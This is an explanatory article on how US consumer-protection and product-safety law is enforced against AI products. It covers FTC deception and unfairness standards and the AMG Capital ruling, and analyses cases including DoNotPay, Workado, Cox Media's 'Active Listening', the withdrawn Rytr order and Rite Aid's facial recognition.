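# Consumer protection enforcement against AI products and the decline of regulatory enforcement in the United States

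## Consumer-protection and product-safety law, and who enforces it

The United States has no general statute on artificial intelligence. Companies that sell AI products are subject to older laws that cover almost any seller: federal and state bans on deceptive and unfair business practices, safety laws for vehicles and household goods, and the private law under which injured people sue manufacturers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1980) explained in a policy letter to two senators that Congress deliberately kept the main federal ban general, because any complete list of forbidden practices would quickly have become outdated and left loopholes.

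The FTC, which polices trade practices, has held under presidents of both parties that AI products get no special treatment. *FTC Rolls Out Targeted AI Enforcement*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, quotes Lina Khan, the agency's chair under President Biden, as saying that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books." Under President Trump, the agency took the same position in a policy statement proposed in July 2026, which the law firm Reed Smith (2026) summarized for its clients.

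### Deception

The general federal ban is in Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws business practices that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. Deception and unfairness are separate grounds, and the FTC needs to prove only one.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot for $15 a month to people over 65 under the headline "Catches every dangerous drug combination." In small grey type at the bottom of the page, the company adds that answers may contain errors. It has tested the chatbot once and found that it missed one in five dangerous combinations.

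The FTC still uses the test for deception that it set out in a letter to Congress (FTC 1983). A seller's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The headline is an express claim, so the FTC can establish its meaning from the words alone, without surveying readers. The agency also does not have to find a customer who believed the claim, because it only has to be likely to mislead people. The company's silence about its failed test is a second possible basis for a deception case, because a seller can deceive by omitting a fact that would correct a claim.

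The company's best defense, the small type, is weak. The FTC judges the net impression of the whole advertisement, and in its view accurate text may not cure a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. Since the company aimed the advertisement at older people, the agency would ask how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. The company might also argue that "every" meant every combination in its database. That argument fails if some reasonable readers take the word literally, because when a claim has two reasonable meanings, the seller is liable for the false one.

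An advertiser is not responsible for outlandish misreadings of its claims (the FTC's example is a buyer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark). The agency also generally leaves alone puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that nobody takes seriously. "The friendliest pharmacist you'll ever meet" would probably pass as puffery. But the FTC once rejected that defense from a seller that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle."

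Materiality is easy to establish here. The FTC presumes it for express claims, for claims that significantly involve health or safety, and for claims the seller knew were false. It also treats materiality and injury as the same thing. Consumers who would have chosen differently if not for the deception are already injured, even if no one has taken a dangerous combination of pills.

The FTC says it looks closely before suing over cheap, frequently bought products that customers can easily judge for themselves, because a seller who wants repeat business has little reason to lie. The drug chatbot is cheap but very hard to judge, because users can't tell a missed dangerous combination from a correct answer that the drugs are safe together.

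### Unfairness

The FTC can find a practice unfair regardless of what the seller claimed. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

The test is this strict because of a fight over the FTC's use of its power in the 1970s. The FTC used to consider whether a practice offended public policy and whether it was immoral or unscrupulous, as well as whether it harmed consumers. According to an FTC history from 2003, the agency misused its power in the 1970s by legislating against perceived violations of public policy, which alarmed Congress. In its 1980 letter, the agency put consumer injury first and stopped treating immorality as an independent ground for finding a practice unfair. Congress wrote the injury test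 into the statute in 1994 and added that public policy may not be the primary basis for a finding of unfairness.

For the drug chatbot, the substantial injury could be a health risk or a small loss spread over many people. If 200,000 subscribers each lose $15 a month, the total is $3 million a month. Emotional distress alone ordinarily does not count, though in 1980 the FTC allowed for exceptions in extreme cases with a clear tangible injury. This limit matters for any chatbot whose main harm is to a user's state of mind.

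The company would argue that its customers could have avoided the injury by asking a pharmacist. The FTC's position only partly answers this argument. The FTC accepts that people can in some sense avoid any injury, for instance by hiring experts to test every product, but considers such precautions too expensive to expect. It also lists withholding critical performance data among the practices that stop people from choosing freely, and the company did not disclose its test result.

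The unfairness charge could fail when the FTC weighs the chatbot's benefits against the harm. The chatbot catches four in five dangerous combinations, some of which its users would otherwise have missed, and the FTC must also consider the burdens of a remedy, including lost innovation. Deception requires no such weighing, so it is the easier charge when there is a false claim. If the company dropped the headline and published its test result, the deception charge would disappear, and the unfairness charge would weaken because informed customers could avoid more of the harm.

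### The FTC's tools and the money each can bring

Banks, federal credit unions, common carriers and airlines fall largely outside the FTC's authority, as do organizations not run for the profit of themselves or their members. Congress designed the commission to be independent of the president, but it has largely lost that independence since President Trump fired its Democratic members. An overview by the FTC (2025) describes the escalating tools the agency can use within its authority.

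The mildest tool is the 6(b) study, named for a section of the FTC Act. The FTC orders companies to answer written questions about their business and practices, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing, and may publish parts of what it learns. The study itself yields no money. A company that ignores the order can be penalized up to $698 a day after a notice and a thirty-day grace period, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the federal government's online register of rules. A full year of penalties would total at most about $255,000, so the pressure to comply comes mainly from the FTC's power to get a court order.

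When the FTC investigates a possible violation, it can use a civil investigative demand to compel documents, testimony, written answers and physical objects. The recipient can ask the full commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Investigations are generally not public, and the FTC collects no money at this stage.

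If the commission then has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint. Many companies prefer to settle through a consent order, in which they accept binding terms without admitting liability and give up their right to appeal. The FTC takes public comment, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make the order final. At this stage, a company pays only what it agrees to pay.

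A company that contests an FTC complaint goes to trial before an administrative law judge inside the agency. It can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court of appeals. Through this process, the FTC can win only an order to stop the conduct.

Once an order is final, whether the company lost or settled, a federal court can impose up to $53,088 for each violation, and each day of continued disobedience counts as a separate violation. If the drug-chatbot company ran its old headline for thirty days after a final order, the daily rule alone would allow nearly $1.6 million in penalties. The $53,088 maximum dates from January 2025. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2026) told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of the price data used to calculate the yearly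 increase.

An ordinary first violation of Section 5 carries no civil penalty, but the FTC can seek penalties for a first offense in two situations. The first is when a company breaks a specific rule and knew or should have known that the rule forbade its conduct. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) gives the rules on telemarketing and product reviews as examples. The second is when the FTC has already won a litigated order against someone else over the same practice, and the new offender actually knew that the practice was unlawful. Consent orders do not count, so a settlement with one chatbot seller does not expose other sellers to penalties.

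### The *AMG Capital* ruling

For about four decades, the FTC got around this by using Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The section lets the agency skip its own trial process and ask a federal judge for an injunction, and many appeals courts held that a judge who could grant an injunction could also order refunds or the surrender of profits.

In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ended the FTC's use of Section 13(b) to obtain money for consumers. The FTC had sued Scott Tucker over payday loans, and a district court had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously reversed. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that an injunction concerns future conduct and that Section 13(b) applies to someone who "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Two years after enacting Section 13(b), Congress had enacted Section 19, which allows consumer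 redress under certain conditions. The Court thought Congress was unlikely to have done so if the FTC could already get the same money without meeting those conditions. The FTC replied that Congress had amended the act in 1994 and 2006 without changing the lower courts' reading, but the justices did not accept that as approval. They said the FTC could ask Congress to address the concern that consumers would go without redress.

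The remaining route for a first violation has two stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The FTC must first complete its own proceeding and obtain a final order. It must then sue in federal court under Section 19 and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The time limit is three years from the violation. In the invented case, the company's own failed test would be strong evidence. A company that had never tested its chatbot would be much harder to charge with dishonesty.

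Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to restore the lost power. The Senate Commerce Committee announced a bill in April 2026 that would let courts order refunds again, and reported that the FTC's Trump-appointed chair agreed Congress should act. According to the sponsors' figures, in a copy of the announcement on Capitol Releases, the FTC returned $11.2 billion to consumers in the five years before the ruling and $2 billion in the five years after. A few very large settlements can dominate such totals, so the drop does not measure the ruling's effect alone. A House bill has the same aim, according to Representative Schakowsky's office. There is still disagreement over whether refunds should require dishonest or fraudulent conduct, as they do under Section 19. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted any new power to include that requirement, while witnesses at a 2021 hearing wanted it left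 out.

### State consumer-protection acts

Neither states nor private citizens can sue under the FTC Act. States have their own laws against unfair or deceptive practices, usually enforced by the state attorney general, under which a first violation can carry a civil penalty. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, and much of the argument in such cases is about how to count violations. If 20,000 Californians bought the drug chatbot, the maximum penalty would be $50 million if a court counted each subscriber as one violation, but a few thousand dollars if it counted each version of the advertisement.

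The state tests can also be looser than the federal one. North Carolina modeled its act on Section 5, but its courts judge unfairness by a list of adjectives and do not ask whether the plaintiff could reasonably have avoided the injury. An argument by the drug-chatbot company that its customers could have asked a pharmacist would therefore count for less there. The lawyer Matthew Sawchak (2012) criticized this approach as unpredictable and urged the courts to adopt the federal limit. State attorneys general can also sue over a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and ask a court to end it.

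### Defects, recalls and private suits

Product-safety law concerns the product itself, regardless of how it was advertised. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers vehicles. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve them before sale. If a safety defect turns up, the manufacturer must notify the agency and the owners and fix it for free. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if a manufacturer resists. An over-the-air update may fix a software defect without a visit to a dealer.

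The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) does similar work for toys, appliances and other household goods. According to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC's 2024 Year in Review*, sellers must report to the agency when they have information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of injury or death. A company that knowingly fails to report faces penalties, which CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) caps at $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series. A company reaches the upper cap after 143 violations, and further violations in the same series do not increase the penalty. Senator Welch's office (2026), arguing for stiffer penalties, cites a treadmill seller that agreed to pay $16.875 million for failing to promptly report a defect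 that injured more than 70 people. Under the U.S. Code, the caps were due to be adjusted for inflation by December 1, 2026, for violations from 2027 on.

People injured by a product can sue its maker under product-liability law, which is mostly state law. They must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. A defect can be a manufacturing error, a design that a reasonable alternative would have made safer, or a missing warning. In many states, the plaintiff need not prove that a manufacturing defect resulted from carelessness. A user hospitalized because the drug chatbot missed a harmful combination could argue defective design and inadequate warning, though whether an app is a "product" is in dispute. A subscriber who only wasted $15 generally has no product-liability claim and would have to sue under a consumer-protection act.

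The table also includes the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that polices lenders and other financial firms, including large banks outside the FTC's jurisdiction.

| Enforcer | Covers | Must prove | Can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Most for-profit businesses | Deception or unfairness | Orders to stop; refunds by the Section 19 route; penalties mainly for breach of an order or rule |
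| State attorneys general | Business with the state's consumers | Deception or unfairness as state law defines it; or a public nuisance | Injunctions, refunds, penalties per violation |
| CFPB | Consumer finance | Unfair, deceptive or abusive practice, or breach of a lending law | Refunds, damages, penalties even for a first violation |
| NHTSA | Vehicles and their equipment | Safety defect or breach of a vehicle standard | Recall with free repair; penalties |
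| CPSC | Household products | Substantial hazard; for penalties, a knowing violation such as failure to report | Repair, replacement or refund; capped penalties |
| Injured people | Products that hurt them | Defect, injury and causation | Damages |

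## False claims about what an AI product can do

Existing law is easiest to apply to an AI product when the seller has made a false claim about it. The FTC can then compare the advertisement with the product, as it would for a mattress or a diet pill, without deciding how AI should behave.

The FTC announced its first group of such cases, five actions it called Operation AI Comply, on September 25, 2024. According to Morrison Foerster, three of them concerned fairly standard money-making schemes. Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine each offered to set customers up with online businesses that AI tools would supposedly make profitable. DoNotPay sold a "robot lawyer." Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce fake customer reviews, and the FTC objected to the tool itself, a theory it later abandoned. Arnold & Porter, in *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses*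 (2024), placed the other four cases squarely within the agency's traditional work against deceptive marketing.

### DoNotPay

DoNotPay sold a chatbot for consumer and legal problems at $36 every two months, with a small-business plan at $49.99 a month. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint* reproduces its advertisements for "the world's first robot lawyer," which the ads said could sue anyone at the press of a button and write "ironclad" demand letters. The company's website also carried a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that compared the robot favorably with human lawyers. A high-school student had written it for a section of the newspaper's site that publishes young people's work.

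The complaint describes how one legal feature handled a subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault. The subscriber typed a short phrase describing the incident. The chatbot asked for any further questions or concerns, then answered every reply with the same irrelevant message about editing a user profile. The service then generated a half-page demand letter containing the short phrase, a sum of money and a warning that failure to settle could lead to a costly judgment.

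DoNotPay built its service from a language-processing model, chatbot software and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to the FTC, none of these was trained on a comprehensive and current body of American law. Employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of the output of most of its legal features, and the company had never hired a lawyer to do so.

The first charge was that DoNotPay's claim to work like a human lawyer was false or misleading, or that the company had no evidence for it at the time. Lack of evidence is the easiest of these to prove. The FTC takes a factual claim about performance to imply that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, so a seller without evidence has misled its customers even if the product turns out to work. The agency therefore did not have to show that DoNotPay's letters were worse than a lawyer's.

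Because a seller must have evidence for a claim before making it, the FTC could easily prove deception if the seller of the hypothetical drug chatbot had never tested it. Dishonesty would be hard to prove in that case, but the seller would have nothing to support "Catches every dangerous drug combination."

The FTC's second charge concerned claims it called false. DoNotPay said it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. It also listed features in its general membership, such as a customized residential lease, that subscribers could not get.

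The State Bar of California had already tried to stop some of this advertising. It opened an investigation in November 2021, and two months later DoNotPay's chief executive promised to drop the "robot lawyer" description. The company kept using it. In June 2023 the Bar sent a cease-and-desist notice, and DoNotPay replied the same day that it had removed the description from its website and related social media. The FTC found the claims still running on TikTok that August and in an app store that November. DoNotPay had faced few consequences for breaking its promise to the Bar, but violating a final FTC order would expose it to penalties.

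DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000, which its lawyers already held in escrow. That amount equals a year's fees from fewer than 900 general members. The company also had to email a notice of the settlement to people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

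The order bars DoNotPay for twenty years from claiming that its service performs like a lawyer or any other professional without "competent and reliable evidence." This means tests, research or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field, which qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively using methods that the profession generally accepts. The company must also keep any test or complaint that casts doubt on a claim until five years after it last makes that claim.

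The order restricts what DoNotPay says about its product but not the product itself. During the public comment period, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for mandatory warnings about inaccurate legal advice. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for audits before and after release, including independent audits from the developer of the underlying AI system. In its replies, published as the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), the agency refused both requests because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient to address its allegations. DoNotPay can therefore keep selling an untested legal chatbot as long as its advertising makes no unsupported claims.

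### Workado

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that classified text as written by a person or by AI. It advertised accuracy above 98 percent across all types of AI-generated text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model was trained only for academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. In tests on non-academic text, the tool was about 53 percent accurate, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing on an even mix of human and AI writing.

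An accuracy figure such as 98 percent supports a claim only if the test material resembles what customers will submit, because a detector can be very accurate on student essays and nearly useless on advertisements. The proposed order required Workado's evidence to be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness." Timeliness matters because a detector's results on last year's AI writing may be a poor guide to its accuracy on this year's. Workado also had to post a description of its evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. How much testing is enough remains unsettled. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) advised clients that the standard was still developing and would probably require information about a model's training as well as its testing.

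The commission made the order final in August 2025. Workado paid nothing, which is unsurprising because it had no earlier order to violate.

### Air AI, FBA Machine and suspended judgments

The cases about business schemes involved much larger sums, but the defendants paid only part of them. Air AI sold business coaching, an "Access Card" for support services, and licenses to resell those services. Its main attraction was "conversational AI" that could supposedly replace human customer-service staff. According to the FTC (2025), the company told buyers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, promised refunds if they did not, and rarely paid them. Some buyers lost as much as $250,000.

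The FTC charged Air AI with deception and with breaking two rules, one on telemarketing and one on the sale of business opportunities. If a company breaks either rule, the FTC can ask a federal court for refunds under Section 19 without first completing its own proceeding.

In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with an $18 million judgment and a ban on selling business opportunities. Because the company and its operators could not pay, the settlement suspended nearly all of the judgment and required a payment of $50,000, about 0.3 percent of the total. The largest alleged loss by a single customer was five times that payment. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), written for clients of the law firm Holland & Knight, reports the $18 million judgment without mentioning the suspension, so readers could easily mistake the judgment for the amount paid.

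According to the FTC, FBA Machine, earlier called Passive Scaling, guaranteed income from online stores run with AI-powered software. The FTC sued in June 2024 and included the case in Operation AI Comply three months later. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* sets the judgment at $15,768,702.41, the amount the FTC alleged that customers lost.

FBA Machine's owner, Bratislav Rozenfeld, had to give up only what remained in frozen accounts at six financial companies and the proceeds from a property in Pompano Beach. Mortgages, the costs of sale and the court-appointed receiver's fees came out of those proceeds first. The court order gives no total for these assets and suspends the rest of the judgment. A New Jersey federal court approved it on July 30, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *New Jersey District Court issued ruling in lawsuit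 against FBA Machine*.

The FTC agreed to suspend the judgment based on sworn statements about the finances of Rozenfeld and his companies. If a court finds that a defendant hid an asset or misstated its value, that defendant immediately owes the full amount, less whatever has already been paid. A defendant who told the truth does not have to pay the rest, and the ban on selling business opportunities may hurt more.

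Growth Cave claimed that its "AI software" would automate "nearly 100%" of the work of setting up and running an online course. According to the FTC, users had to upload their own advertisements, set their own appointments and write the messages the software sent to potential customers. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) reports that the settlement, announced in January 2026, barred the sellers from falsely claiming that a product uses AI to raise profits or efficiency. The FTC had put nearly identical wording in its 2025 orders against Ascend Ecom, FBA Machine and the company behind Ecommerce Empire Builders. It also settled with Click Profit, which had promised guaranteed passive income from "cutting-edge AI technology," according to PPC Land's *FTC settles with e-commerce scheme operators in massive fraud case*.

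### "Active Listening"

Cox Media Group, an Atlanta-based broadcasting and marketing business, was the largest company in these cases. It sold local firms a service called Active Listening, which supposedly used AI to pick up conversations through people's phones, televisions and smart speakers and show them relevant advertisements. The FTC alleged in May 2026 that the service used no voice data, and that Cox and two small marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, were reselling email lists from data brokers at a high markup. It also alleged that the lists did not match the areas customers had paid to reach.

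The companies also told buyers that the people overheard had opted in, because app users accept terms of service. The FTC said that clicking through mandatory terms is not consent to such an invasive practice, and that the service would have broken Section 5 even if it had worked.

The FTC also charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works with giving Cox the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, because they supplied the sales pitches and answers that Cox passed on to customers. The agency had recently withdrawn a charge of this kind against Rytr, but in that case any deception would have come from Rytr's users, while the sales materials given to Cox were themselves deceptive.

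Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the two smaller firms $25,000 each, for refunds to Cox's customers. The FTC (2026) announced on August 27 that the orders were final. The full $930,000 announced was payable. According to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight over fake AI*, the companies' lawyers already held the money in escrow, and it was due within eight days of the orders taking effect. None of the three firms admitted wrongdoing.

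| Defendant | Claim | Legal theory | Announced | Payable | Size of company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Chatbot works like a human lawyer | Deception, including claims without evidence | $193,000 | $193,000 | Small subscription business |
| Workado | Detector is 98% accurate | Deception, including claims without evidence | No payment | Nothing | Small software seller |
| Air AI | AI replaces staff and earns buyers large sums | Deception; telemarketing and business-opportunity rules | $18 million | $50,000 | Six related companies, three owners |
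| FBA Machine | AI-powered stores guarantee income | Deception; business-opportunity rule; law protecting customer reviews | $15.8 million | Frozen accounts and net proceeds of one property | Nine related companies, one owner |
| Cox Media Group | AI targets ads from overheard conversations | Deception | $880,000 | $880,000 | Large media group |
| MindSift | Same | Deception; supplying the means to deceive | $25,000 | $25,000 | Small marketing firm |
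| 1010 Digital Works | Same | Deception; supplying the means to deceive | $25,000 | $25,000 | Marketing firm with a single owner |

The companies in the table faced announced sums totaling about $19.1 million and had to pay about $1.17 million, or 6 percent. Cox accounts for three-quarters of the amount payable. These figures exclude FBA Machine, whose payment has no stated total.

### Enforcement under two administrations

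Lawyers who advise AI companies have generally described this record as continuous. Fleischaker (2026) wrote in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that enforcement against misleading AI claims had, if anything, intensified. The votes partly support her. All five commissioners, three Democrats and two Republicans, approved the final DoNotPay order days before President Trump took office. Republican commissioners then unanimously approved the Workado, Air AI, FBA Machine and Cox settlements.

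The policy also suits an administration that wants AI companies to grow. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair under Trump, told a Senate committee in April 2026 that the agency was encouraging growth in the AI market by pursuing those who undermine innovation through deception. On this view, enforcement against deceptive AI companies helps the honest ones.

The number of new cases the agency brought is less clear. Fleischaker counted more than a dozen "AI washing" cases (cases about exaggerated or invented AI capabilities) begun in 2025, but she did not list them. DLA Piper, writing in February 2026, counted only three filed since April 2025, including Workado and Air AI. The two firms may be using different definitions, and their periods do not match exactly. The lower count is closer to the number of cases that can be identified by name.

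Some of the later cases also began under President Biden. FTC file numbers start with the fiscal year the agency opened the matter. Workado's number begins with 23 and the three Active Listening numbers begin with 24, so staff opened all four files while Lina Khan was chair. Cox had stopped or largely wound down the service by the middle of 2024. The Trump-era commission deserves credit for finishing these cases when it could have dropped them, but they are weak evidence that it was finding new cases at the same rate.

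### Which companies the cases reached

A more critical reading is that the FTC has mostly pursued small sellers and get-rich schemes and left the developers of leading models alone. The first part is largely right. Six of the nine FTC cases of this type described here, counting the Active Listening firms as one case, concerned promises of income: Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine, Air AI, Click Profit and Growth Cave.

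Cox is the clearest exception, because it is a large media group that sold a marketing service to ordinary businesses. DoNotPay and Workado were small, but neither promised to make its customers rich. These cases show that deception law can reach well beyond fraud by fly-by-night sellers.

No case contradicts the claim about leading developers. DoNotPay came closest, because its service relied on ChatGPT, but the FTC charged only DoNotPay, which had told customers that its service worked like a lawyer. OpenAI had made no such claim. The FTC also rejected a request for audits from the underlying developer, which would have brought OpenAI indirectly into the case. *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, reported that the agency opened an investigation of leading AI firms in September 2026, but an investigation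 falls well short of a charge.

Favoritism is one possible explanation for the FTC's focus on small schemes, but the law also makes them easier to pursue. The agency has rules against false earnings claims in telemarketing and in the sale of business opportunities, which give it a direct route to refunds. It has no comparable rule on how accurate a chatbot must be. A leading developer that publishes its test results and avoids precise promises makes few claims the FTC could call false, even if its product harms people. If the agency did sue over an unsupported claim, a rich company could afford to contest the case for years, and for a first violation it would risk little more than an order to stop making the claim.

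## The Rytr order and its withdrawal

The FTC objected that Rytr's software wrote convincing customer reviews for people who might never have used the product they were reviewing. It did not accuse Rytr, as it had DoNotPay, of exaggerating what its software could do. The main question was therefore whether the maker of a general tool is liable for what customers do with it. In 2024 the FTC took the position that Rytr was liable, and a year later it withdrew its order against the company.

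### The service and the charges

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 "use cases," including emails, blog posts, story plots and advertisements. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, $9 a month bought 100,000 characters of text and $29 a month bought unlimited text. The company earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023. In April 2021 it had added a "Testimonial & Review" use case. A user chose a language and a tone, such as "convincing" or "worried," typed a few keywords and received up to three drafts.

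The drafts contained facts that the user had never supplied. One user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo," and the software wrote a review in the voice of a delighted owner whose dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Another asked for a review of a roofing company after calling it for an inspection, and the software wrote as if it were a professional roofer who had used the company for more than two years.

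According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers had generated more than 10,000 reviews each, and 630 had generated more than 100. One subscriber produced over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another produced over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or more than 1,260 a day. A third signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

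The FTC first charged Rytr with giving its users the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Under this doctrine, a company can break Section 5 by equipping others to deceive the public, even if it never deals with the public itself. The second charge was unfairness. The FTC argued that fake reviews take sales from honest competitors and lead shoppers to waste money, and that readers cannot tell such reviews from real ones. It saw no benefit to weigh against this harm because it believed the review feature had "no or de minimis" legitimate use.

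The commission voted 3–2 to bring the case, as National Law Review reported, with both Republicans opposed. Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid nothing. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on December 16, 2024, barred it for twenty years from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as generating" reviews or testimonials. The order changed little for Rytr, which had dropped the review feature before the FTC announced the settlement and could still sell a general writing tool that would draft a review on request. Its main effect was to warn other developers that the FTC might hold them liable for their users' deception.

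### The dissents

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traced the first charge to a 1922 Supreme Court case against Winsted Hosiery, which sold clothing falsely labeled as wool. Winsted argued that it had deceived nobody because the retailers knew the labels were false, but the Court held the company responsible for giving retailers the means to defraud their customers.

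Ferguson argued that the FTC had traditionally used the doctrine against two kinds of supplier. Some sold goods that were deceptive in themselves or useful only for breaking the law, such as mislabeled art or the punch boards that shops used for illegal lotteries. Others wrote false sales material that someone else repeated to consumers, as the organizers of pyramid schemes do. He argued that Rytr had done neither, because a customer could use its tool to draft an honest review. He wrote that under the majority's theory, the makers of pencils and word processors would also be liable.

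Ferguson argued that the FTC can pursue the seller of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to break the law. His main precedent was a case against the Waltham Watch Company, which had licensed its trademark to a clock seller. An appeals court held Waltham liable because it knew the seller was using the name to mislead buyers and did nothing. Ferguson found the same principle in copyright law. The Supreme Court cleared Sony over its Betamax video recorders, which had substantial lawful uses, but ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster because it had set out to promote infringement.

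He also warned that punishing a company for a tool that helps people write raises First Amendment problems, and that AI was too new for aggressive regulation. He accepted that he might have supported the complaint if the review feature had no legitimate use, as alleged, but he had seen no evidence of that.

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, the other Republican, Holyoak (2024), focused on unfairness. The FTC had not alleged that any user had posted a draft, and she questioned why Rytr would offer users three versions to compare if it expected them to post its text blindly. She also thought the majority had ignored the benefits. For example, a draft review of a dog shampoo that mentioned shedding might remind the owner that the shampoo had made the shedding worse, which could lead to a more useful review. Holyoak considered the ban too broad, and she objected to using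 settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject.

### The withdrawal

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its *2025 AI Action Plan*, which called for a review of all FTC investigations begun under President Biden to ensure that they did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation." It also called for a review of all the agency's final orders, and for the agency to seek to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden.

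On December 22, 2025, the FTC set the Rytr order aside by a vote of 2–0. Ferguson, by then the chair, and Mark Meador were the only commissioners. Because Rytr consented, the FTC could skip the formal notice and thirty-day reply period that its rules otherwise require. The law firm Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the FTC appeared to have reopened an order on its own initiative only once or twice in the previous two decades.

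The commissioners gave five reasons in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*:

1. Rytr had not supplied deceptive marketing material. The complaint alleged only that customers might have used the tool to create some, and it gave no example of a false review that anyone had used.
2. The service was not inherently deceptive, because it could produce an editable first draft of an honest review. The commissioners wrote that the complaint itself acknowledged this use. In fact, the paragraph they cited mentions only "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews" produced with little effort.
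3. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that its customers were deceiving people. It pointed to the heavy users but never connected them to a violation or to a published review.
4. The unfairness charge lacked facts showing that consumers had suffered injury or were likely to. The FTC had also offered no evidence that the service's benefits were negligible.
5. An order with no violation behind it protects nobody, so keeping it was against the public interest and placed an undue burden on AI innovation.

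The last reason depends entirely on the other four. The commissioners presented no evidence that the ban had held back Rytr or any other company. They reopened the case in response to the AI Action Plan, but repeated the legal argument the two dissenters had made before Trump took office.

### Rite Aid

The FTC had used the same unfairness test against an AI system in December 2023, when it sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition. The FTC (2023) alleged that a system in some stores compared shoppers' faces with a database of at least tens of thousands of people whom the company suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing, and alerted employees on their phones when it found a match. Rite Aid had obtained the technology from two vendors, both of which disclaimed its accuracy, and had not tested it before using it.

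Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, the system generated more than 900 alerts for a single database entry across more than 130 stores. Employees followed shoppers, searched them, ordered them to leave and called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. They called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a photograph of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair."

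The FTC identified Black, Asian, Latino and women shoppers as the most likely to be harmed. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were also more likely to have low confidence scores, and so more likely to be wrong. Rite Aid had never checked whether the system's accuracy varied by race or sex.

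Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition. The company said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and had used the system in only a limited number of stores, according to Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023).

The two cases differ on the substantial injury element of the unfairness test. Shoppers and review readers could not easily have avoided the harm, since Rite Aid concealed its cameras' purpose and readers cannot tell which reviews a machine invented. The FTC said little about benefits in either complaint, dismissing them in one sentence in Rite Aid. But in Rite Aid the agency could describe people whom employees had searched, accused and thrown out, while in Rytr it could not identify one reader whom a generated review had misled.

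The harm at Rite Aid was also more direct, because the company's own employees acted on the instructions in the alerts. Rytr's software could harm someone only if a customer published a draft and a reader relied on it.

### Precedent against foreseeable misuse

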